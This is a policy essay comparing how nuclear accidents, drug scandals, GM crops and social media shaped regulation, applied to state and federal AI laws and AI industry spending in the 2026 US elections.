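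No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the risk fell, because meltdowns are so rare. At the time of the accident in March 1979, the country's reactors had completed roughly a tenth of their operating time to date. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of happening that early.

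Oversight also had serious gaps. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reported in the 1990s that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made, and that another 76 remained undone at at least 62 plants. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had wanted an earlier inspection but let the plant run for several more weeks. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced that decision. The NRC was stricter than most regulators, but it didn't always use its full powers when it had reason to.

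### Why companies stopped building reactors

American utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and they eventually cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. This timing doesn't fit well with the claim, often made by supporters of nuclear power, that the rules adopted after the accident ended reactor construction in the United States. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, but growth then slowed sharply, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. High interest rates also made projects that took a decade to build especially expensive.

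Construction costs were also rising before the accident. Among reactors finished before 1979, those begun in the early 1970s cost more than twice as much per unit of capacity, after inflation, as those begun in 1967 (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, 2016). The AEC was tightening safety rules in those years, which may have caused part of the increase.

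The new rules after 1979 probably mattered most for the 92 plants that already had construction permits. Builders who had already poured concrete and laid cables might have to tear out finished work while interest on their loans grew. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. It also reports that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explained only part of the rise.

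Poor management can make the same reactor much more expensive. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models one reactor design built in 72 months by a well-run project and in 98 months by a more typical one. It assumes that workers on the slower project are 25% less productive, a figure based on the recent Vogtle reactors in Georgia. Late supplies account for more than nine months of the delay but only 4.9% of the extra construction cost, so most of the extra cost in the model comes from low productivity and redoing work.

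These categories can conceal the effect of regulation. An accountant would record time workers spend waiting for an inspector as low productivity, and a weld redone because the rules changed as rework. Regulation probably added a lot to the cost of reactors under construction in 1979, but the collapse in new orders seems to have begun mainly for other reasons. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, finds tension between safety and cost throughout the industry's history, which makes it hard to blame a single accident.

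### Whether the rules addressed the largest risks

Before 1979 the NRC had concentrated on the most dramatic accident that engineers could imagine, the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe. The Kemeny Commission found that the agency had neglected small failures, which happen more often and leave more room for human error. Licence applicants had to analyse what would happen if one component failed, but not if two failed independently. In this case, the disaster at Three Mile Island corrected the neglect by showing how a small fault could destroy a reactor.

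Public fear of nuclear power did less to reduce the risks of the alternatives. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *Electricity generation and health* that air pollution from coal caused about 24.5 deaths in Europe per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with less than 0.1 from all causes for nuclear power. Wherever a utility burned coal because a reactor had become too expensive or too unpopular, more people probably died, but nobody held hearings about these deaths because they didn't come from an accident at a single power station.

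Drug regulation became strictest before a drug goes on sale, the stage at which Kelsey had stopped thalidomide. Oversight of drugs already on the market was weaker. In 2004 evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes became a scandal, and critics accused the FDA of acting too slowly. The Asterisk review reports that the share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Public confidence fell even though the FDA was still a strict regulator by most standards.

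### When a disaster produces a law

Scholars often say that new regulation follows tragedy. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines that claim through the 1938 drug law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It had tested the medicine's taste and colour but not its safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress had been arguing for years about how to replace the 1906 drug law. By then it had settled most of the disagreements but hadn't acted (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*), and the deaths hastened the final vote.

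Having a bill ready matters because public attention fades quickly. Kennedy signed the law only about three months after the Post's article on Kelsey, which left little time to write a complicated bill from scratch. People who had already drafted one could offer it as the answer to a tragedy they hadn't foreseen. Kefauver still lost his measures on prices, but those who had prepared early had far more influence than someone who started work in July.

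A disaster can also change regulation without a new law if an agency already has enough power. The NRC could withhold licences and impose new requirements after Three Mile Island because Congress had given it those powers years before. Officials also used existing powers to tighten offshore drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon. Herder (2023) warns in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that attention to one notorious drug can obscure institutional problems that long predate the drug. The Kemeny Commission avoided this mistake at Three Mile Island by investigating the NRC as well as the reactor.

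California, New York and Illinois could not respond to an AI disaster as the NRC did in 1979, because their frontier safety laws don't let an agency block a dangerous model. Legislators would have to pass a new law, and any bill already waiting would have an advantage. The drug law would need major changes to work for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that drug approval depends on a clearly defined product, tests for harms that scientists know how to measure, and a regulator that can see when a company is running those tests. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools the next day.

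## Distrust that led to stalemate: genetically modified crops and social media

European governments have argued since the 1990s about whether farmers may grow genetically modified (GM) crops, and the US Congress has held hearings on social media since 2018 without passing a general safety law. Distrust was widespread in both cases, but it led to stalemate instead of the strict oversight imposed on drug makers and nuclear operators. Critics of GM crops and of social media have never agreed on what the harm is, whereas thalidomide's critics could point to one drug and one unmistakable injury.

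### Why Europe stopped approving GM crops

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. Ministers said for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers hadn't lied, but that their campaign of reassurance had left the public feeling betrayed.

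Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission allowed imports of soybeans that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller. Officials were again asking people to trust expert advice about food, although the soybeans had nothing to do with BSE. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most EU governments, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks.

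From October 1998 until May 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. In 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products, although no legislature had voted for a moratorium. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, requiring food makers to label any ingredient with more than 0.9% GM content and the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess each crop. The Commission then started approving imports again, but governments still couldn't agree on what farmers could plant.

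### How governments failed to decide

An application goes through these steps:

1. The company submits its safety data through a national authority.
2. EFSA assesses the risks and publishes its opinion.
3. The Commission drafts a decision.
4. National officials vote on the draft. They can adopt or reject it only by a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant 55% of governments representing 65% of the EU's population.
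5. If there is no qualified majority either way, governments vote again in an appeal committee.
6. If they are still deadlocked, the Commission may decide alone. Before 2011 the rules told it to go ahead with its draft.

If governments representing 60% of the population oppose a crop and those representing 20% support it, the vote neither approves nor rejects it. Abstentions make deadlock more likely because the 65% needed for either result is a share of the whole population, including that of countries that abstain. Germany, with about 19% of that population, has often abstained because its coalition parties disagreed. When it does, supporters need 65 of the remaining 81 percentage points, or about four-fifths, to approve a crop, and opponents need as many to reject it.

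The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 to European farmers. A court ruled in 2013 that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. The 19 fell short of a qualified majority under the voting weights of the time, so the Commission should have approved the crop. It still hadn't when governments deadlocked over the maize again in 2017.

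The Commission was bolder about imports and approved dozens of GM crops for food and animal feed after similar deadlocks. Governments could vote against a crop, or abstain, and leave the Commission to take the blame at home for the approval.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in processing GM crop approvals and that nine national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. Even after the ruling, 22 of the 27 EU governments voted in 2009 to let Austria and Hungary keep their bans.

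That vote suggested a compromise in which governments that disagreed about a crop would let each country choose. Under a 2015 directive, a country can opt out of growing a GM crop that the EU has approved, for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries and four regions in two others did so within months. Even so, votes on new crops for cultivation kept ending in deadlock.

### What the deadlock did to safety

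The EU's procedure was supposed to separate risky crops from safe ones, but governments that opposed GM crops usually voted against them whatever EFSA concluded. Companies therefore gained little by making their crops safer or their evidence better, and most stopped trying to sell GM seed in Europe. The German company BASF waited about 13 years for approval of a potato that produced starch for industry, won it in 2010, and gave up on the European market two years later. Monsanto withdrew most of its pending applications for cultivation in 2013. European farmers were left with one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain.

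European consumers still bought food produced with GM crops, because Europe's farm animals eat large amounts of imported GM soy. Farmers and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. The US National Academies found in 2016 no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, so the deadlock probably prevented little or no illness.

Defenders of the European approach reply that it did what voters asked. In a 2010 survey for the Commission, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The early crops mostly helped farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a small risk, and they had learned from BSE that experts could be wrong for a decade. Some people also objected to a few companies controlling the seed supply, which no safety test could address. Caution may also have spared Europe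 from weedkiller-resistant weeds, which the National Academies described as a major problem where farmers had relied heavily on GM crops.

This is a good argument for a ban, but the EU never passed one. Its law offered approval to crops that passed a safety assessment, but governments withheld approval for reasons that often had little to do with safety. The 2015 directive made the process more honest by letting them state those reasons openly. Precaution may have given voters what they wanted, but Europe still had no regulator whose judgment could settle a dispute over a particular crop.

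The dispute has since moved to new genomic techniques such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules covered plants made this way. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Seed would carry a label but food would not. Plants made to tolerate weedkillers, Monsanto's original kind of product, would stay under the stricter rules. The negotiators made progress by setting different rules for plants that earlier disputes had treated as a single category.

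### Eight years of hearings on social media

In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on up to 87 million of its users. Three years later Frances Haugen, a former employee, told senators about the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In January 2024 Zuckerberg and four other technology executives testified together, and he apologised to families whose children had come to harm.

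The public was at least as unhappy as the senators. In a 2021 poll by the Washington Post and the Schar School at George Mason University, 72% of internet users had little or no trust in Facebook to handle their personal information responsibly. Pew found in 2023 that 81% of adults wanted social media companies to get parents' consent before letting minors open accounts.

Congress did pass a few narrow laws. In 2018 it made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking, in 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down sexual images shared without consent. Each law dealt with a specific problem, and few legislators wanted to defend the other side. Broader bills did worse, even when they started with very large majorities.

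| Bill | Furthest vote | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | House committee, 53–2 | Californians feared it would override their stronger state law |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 | Senate committee, 28–0 | Civil liberties groups feared states would use it to suppress information for gay and transgender teenagers |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Senate, 91–3 | House Republican leaders had free speech concerns |
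| KIDS Act, 2026 | House, 267–117 | Leading senators reject it as too weak |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2026 | Senate committee, unanimous | The House has passed a different standard |

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to young users. The latest Senate version has 76 co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The House version, part of a larger package called the KIDS Act, is weaker and requires only "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms.

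A company could satisfy the House bill by writing sensible policies and enforcing them. Under a duty of care, a regulator could also ask whether the product's design was hurting children despite those policies. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) quotes Blumenthal calling the House's revised version "dead in the Senate".

The House passed its bill anyway on June 29, 2026, under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The vote was 267 to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026), only 11 votes more than necessary. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The bill still needed a vote of the full Senate, and if it passed, the two chambers would have to reconcile their versions.

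*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that by mid-November advocates were looking to the annual defence bill to pass online safety measures. The Senate's draft included a measure, much narrower than KOSA, that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Any bill that doesn't pass both chambers by early January expires with this Congress. Agreement about a harm isn't always enough to pass a law. In January the Senate passed a bill letting people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and ten months later the House had not taken it up.

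### What divides the companies' critics

The two chambers disagree about which harms to regulate. The Senate bill covers eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, while the House list covers threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices. A prosecutor can show that a dealer sold a teenager drugs through an app, but it is much harder to show that an app made a teenager depressed, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that broad reviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. A small average association could still hide serious harm to some children, so the research doesn't settle which list is right.

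The First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech, makes the longer list riskier. A platform with a duty to prevent anxiety might delete lawful posts about war or suicide to protect itself. NetChoice, a technology industry group, and free speech groups both make this objection, the latter for their own reasons. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression opposes even the House bill because it would let officials redesign platforms where people talk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that platforms would demand passports or face scans to identify minors.

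Preemption of state laws has also divided people who otherwise want regulation. The House committee approved the KIDS Act in March on a party-line vote. The committee's leading Democrat, Frank Pallone, accepted the bill in June after a compromise that let states pass stricter laws. Senator Maria Cantwell thought a weak law could be worse than none. Roll Call reports that she still thought companies could use the bill to get rid of lawsuits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California.

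The parties also distrust the companies for opposite reasons. Many Democrats think platforms leave up too much false or hateful material, and many Republicans think platforms censor conservatives. In a 2020 Pew survey, 90% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats thought it likely that social media sites intentionally censored political views. That year, Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for repealing Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post, but Trump wanted platforms to remove less and Biden wanted them to remove more. Section 230 was still in force when Biden left office.

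Industry lobbying is another possible explanation for the stalemate. Companies seem to prefer the House bill, though delay suits them better than either bill. But lobbying can't fully account for it, since Cantwell and the free speech groups have opposed the House bill for opposite reasons, and companies that want no law can benefit from divisions they didn't create.

### Australia's age limit

Australia's Parliament took eight days in November 2024 to pass a law requiring social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Both main parties supported it. The law took effect on December 10, 2025, and covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. A company that fails to take "reasonable steps" can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

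An age limit let Australian legislators avoid the argument that has held up KOSA. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a government-commissioned study in which about 70% of children aged 10 to 15 who used social media had seen harmful content, more than half had experienced cyberbullying and about 14% grooming. A parent worried about any of these harms could support the law without deciding which mattered most. Australia also has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only a narrower protection for political communication that its courts have read into the constitution.

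The results so far are modest. Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. But one child can have accounts on several platforms and open new ones. eSafety also surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The table combines figures from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) with others eSafety published alongside it.

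| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought those without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat supportive of the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

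About a fifth of the children who would otherwise have had accounts no longer did. Half of those who kept an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Children reported little change in their wellbeing, though three months is a short time in which to expect any. The rise in unaware parents may be a side effect if children have started hiding what they do.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents over a similar period. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. This may reflect a small effect of the ban, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

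Communications Minister Anika Wells accused the platforms of doing the minimum because they "want these laws to fail" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*). In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October it was reportedly preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). Opponents challenged the ban in Australia's highest court, which heard the case in November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

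Australia has avoided the American form of stalemate, in which no law passes. Its law could still resolve little if the court strikes down the age limit or platforms keep letting most children in. Australia will have strict oversight if the regulator wins large fines and the platforms start checking ages properly.

### How a majority for regulation can defeat every rule

People who share a distrust of an industry don't necessarily agree on how to regulate it. Suppose 80% of legislators want to regulate social media, half of them through a duty of care and half through narrower rules. If each half prefers the other's bill to nothing, either bill can pass with 80% of the vote. But if each half would rather have no law than the other's bill, both bills fail by 60% to 40%.

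The outcome therefore depends on how people see their second choice. Preemption makes a second choice look worse because a weak federal law can override a strong state law. Pallone's change of position shows that removing this threat can win votes. Distrust can also make compromise harder, since people who think a company is dishonest tend to suspect any bill it says it can accept.

Distrust of AI companies could also lead to stalemate. Some people fear losing their jobs, some fear for their privacy, and others fear that humans will lose control of the technology. A bill that tried to address all three fears would give each group, and the companies, something to oppose. Illinois legislators limited themselves to disclosure and audits for catastrophic risks, and no member of the state's House voted against these measures.

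## Industry money, federal preemption and the 2026 US elections

In 2025 large AI companies and their investors supported a plan to stop American states from regulating AI. In 2026 they and their executives spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. Olson's theory predicts that a few rich companies will usually beat a large, scattered majority. If distrust limits what an industry's money can buy, the effect should be visible in these two years, because the companies had never been richer and polls already showed that public opinion was against them.

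### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Preemption usually comes with federal rules to replace the state ones, but this moratorium included none. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, tied it to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with him and then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

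The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Opponents also had motives other than distrust of AI companies. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and state officials have reason to protect their own powers whatever they think of the industry.

Republicans tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws the administration considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from those states. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 took effect in January as planned.

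### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal preemption with concessions to the states' defenders. Their 269-page draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, and states could still regulate how people use AI. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, whereas the state laws cap penalties per violation. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

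On paper, the public would lose little of what California, New York and Illinois already require, because the draft copies much of it. The bigger loss would be the states' freedom to add to those rules for three years, a long time for a technology that changes every few months. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state AI law into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

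The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. As with the Kids Online Safety Act, few organised groups supported a compromise that most people might prefer to no legislation.

### How the RAISE Act became weaker

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it afterwards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Hochul pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's.

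The amended law also dropped a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither California nor Illinois has such a ban, so removing it changed the nature of the law more than reducing the fines did.

Technology trade groups had lobbied against the bill, and the industry's largest super PAC network supported the final version. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows a shift towards the industry's position and a motive, but not that lobbying caused the shift. Hochul had other reasons to want a law like California's, including more uniform rules for companies across states and the president's threat the same month to sue states with burdensome laws. Voters could also punish her at the polls, but few voters follow amendments to a bill that has already passed. The industry did much better here than in the Senate's 99–1 vote.

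### Two super PAC networks

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics in both parties. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other large donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna Brockman.

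Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. This network wants stronger safeguards and has fought federal attempts to preempt state laws. Carson also heads its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit (WYSU, 2026). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go towards elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

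The two sides disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both want some safeguards, and Carson told CNBC he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

### Why the published totals differ

Journalists have published very different totals for AI money in this election. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, KERA News (2026) put the amount raised at just over half that. The highest figure is from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), but most of it isn't AI money.

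| Total | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $75 million | KERA News | Money Leading the Future had raised by June 2026 |
| More than $140 million | Axios | Money Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April |
| More than $200 million | CNBC | Money both networks said they had raised by early July |
| At least $44 million | CNBC | Both networks' spending on congressional candidates to the end of June |
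| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks' spending in all the primaries |
| $79 million | Stan | All AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races |
| $250 million | White | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |

The totals that groups announce can include pledges, which donors may not honour, and nonprofit money that can't be spent on elections. The $79 million is the best measure of AI money in congressional races. It is consistent with White's $250 million, because crypto groups spent about $170 million of that. Smaller groups outside the two networks account for part of the gap between $79 million and Sledge's total.

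### The New York primary

More than a quarter of that $79 million went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, in large part because he had pushed for a stricter law than the one Hochul signed.

Groups that favour regulation spent more than twice as much to support Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million for him, while Stan reports about $15 million from Public First alone. The higher figure includes other donors, probably including Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. Larsen had pledged $3.5 million a week before the vote, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

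Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the seat went to Lasher, who holds similar views. It is also doubtful that the group's money caused the loss, since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leading the Future stayed silent about the result, which a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. The result doesn't support the theory that AI money backfires either, since Bores lost with far more of that money supporting him than opposing him.

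The spending may also have been meant to discourage other candidates from supporting stricter rules. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that these super PACs want to send a message to candidates who are considering it (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). This effect would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduce. But the campaign against Bores didn't deter Illinois legislators, who passed their AI law, with its audit requirement, while that campaign was still under way.

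### The retreat to safe seats

By late October the two networks had put $8.5 million into the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), about a sixth of what they had spent in the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

Sledge's explanation is that the industry realised how unpopular it had become. A simpler motive, gaining long-term allies in Congress, would have produced some of the same pattern. Most congressional districts reliably elect one party, so the primary decides who represents them. Few people vote in primaries, and a candidate who wins with a donor's early help may remain an ally for decades.

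That motive doesn't explain why donations stopped. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and an employee of the investor Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin want AI regulation, and their publication's reporting helped prompt the protest at OpenAI, but a network that can't keep its donors has a problem that winning safe seats won't solve. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

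Leading the Future also started supporting politicians who disagreed with it. It spent $200,000 to help Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The November results

On November 3, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Among competitive races, the industry spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

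Many commentators concluded that the industry had lost. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that anger over data centers helped Democrats and describes super PACs that struggled to turn money into victories. White reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, and that $74.7 million went to the losing side. But $64 million of this was crypto money in Ohio's US Senate race.

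The table shows the races on White's list where AI groups spent at least $200,000. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance wants stronger regulation.

| Race | Republican | AI money for the Republican | AI money against | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham | $4.1 million, Leading the Future | None listed | Lost |
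| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | None listed | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques | $960,000, Public First, in the primary | None listed | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | None listed | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout | $509,000, Leading the Future, in the primary | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
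| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts | $263,000, Public First, in the primary | None listed | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Gabe Evans | None listed | $600,000, Public First | Lost |

Six of the seven Republicans lost, whichever kind of AI group had supported or opposed them. Marques lost even with the support of the network that wants more regulation. A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the AI money.

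### Whether AI money hurt the candidates it supported

Republicans also lost in places that AI groups ignored. *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (Sifry, 2026) describes a North Carolina district that Trump carried by 14 points in 2024. The Democrat there, Lakesha Womack, had spent only $55,000 by mid-October and ran no television advertisements, yet she beat an incumbent who had spent nearly $2 million. Since Republicans were losing seats like this one, Graham could have lost South Carolina even if nobody had known or cared who paid for the advertisements in that race.

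The crypto industry's results support the same conclusion. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the crypto super PAC Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake had claimed a 91% success rate in 2024, so the same method did worse in close races, even though the industry doesn't build AI models or threaten many people's jobs.

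Win rates are also poor evidence that the money worked, because a super PAC that backs only favourites will win most of its races even if its advertisements persuade nobody. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. Irwin, in *What the first AI elections tell us*, observed that the group was claiming credit for sure winners, while Public First took more risks in close races.

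Money spent on safe seats could still get the industry what it needs. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation may be as useful as people who can pass laws. A committee chair can delay a bill for months without a public vote. How those members act when Congress writes an AI bill will show whether the money worked, but by then few voters will remember who paid for a primary campaign in 2026.

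To measure whether AI money hurts a candidate, researchers could start by comparing Graham with Republican candidates in similar states who had no AI money. If those candidates did 15 points worse than Trump had in 2024 and Graham did 18 points worse, the money and the attacks on it might have lowered her result by up to 3 points. But super PACs don't choose races at random, and Graham may have been an unusually weak candidate. A better test would be to show each voter one of two attack ads, chosen at random. The ads would be identical except that one names AI companies as the candidate's backers and the other names, say, insurers.

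Campaigns may already have run tests like this in private. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, including one that attacked Buckhout for the AI super PAC money behind her. Democrats and their allies ran two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for this message unless their own research showed that it worked. That inference is reasonable, but the group campaigns against large technology companies, and the research isn't public. The most common advertisements in its count were about the cost of living and political corruption, which voters can care about without caring about AI safety.

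Some Republicans used the message too. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whom the White House had pressured to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs and won a state Senate race. The super PACs' own advertisements suggest they thought AI was a bad subject to raise with voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called a congressional candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI.

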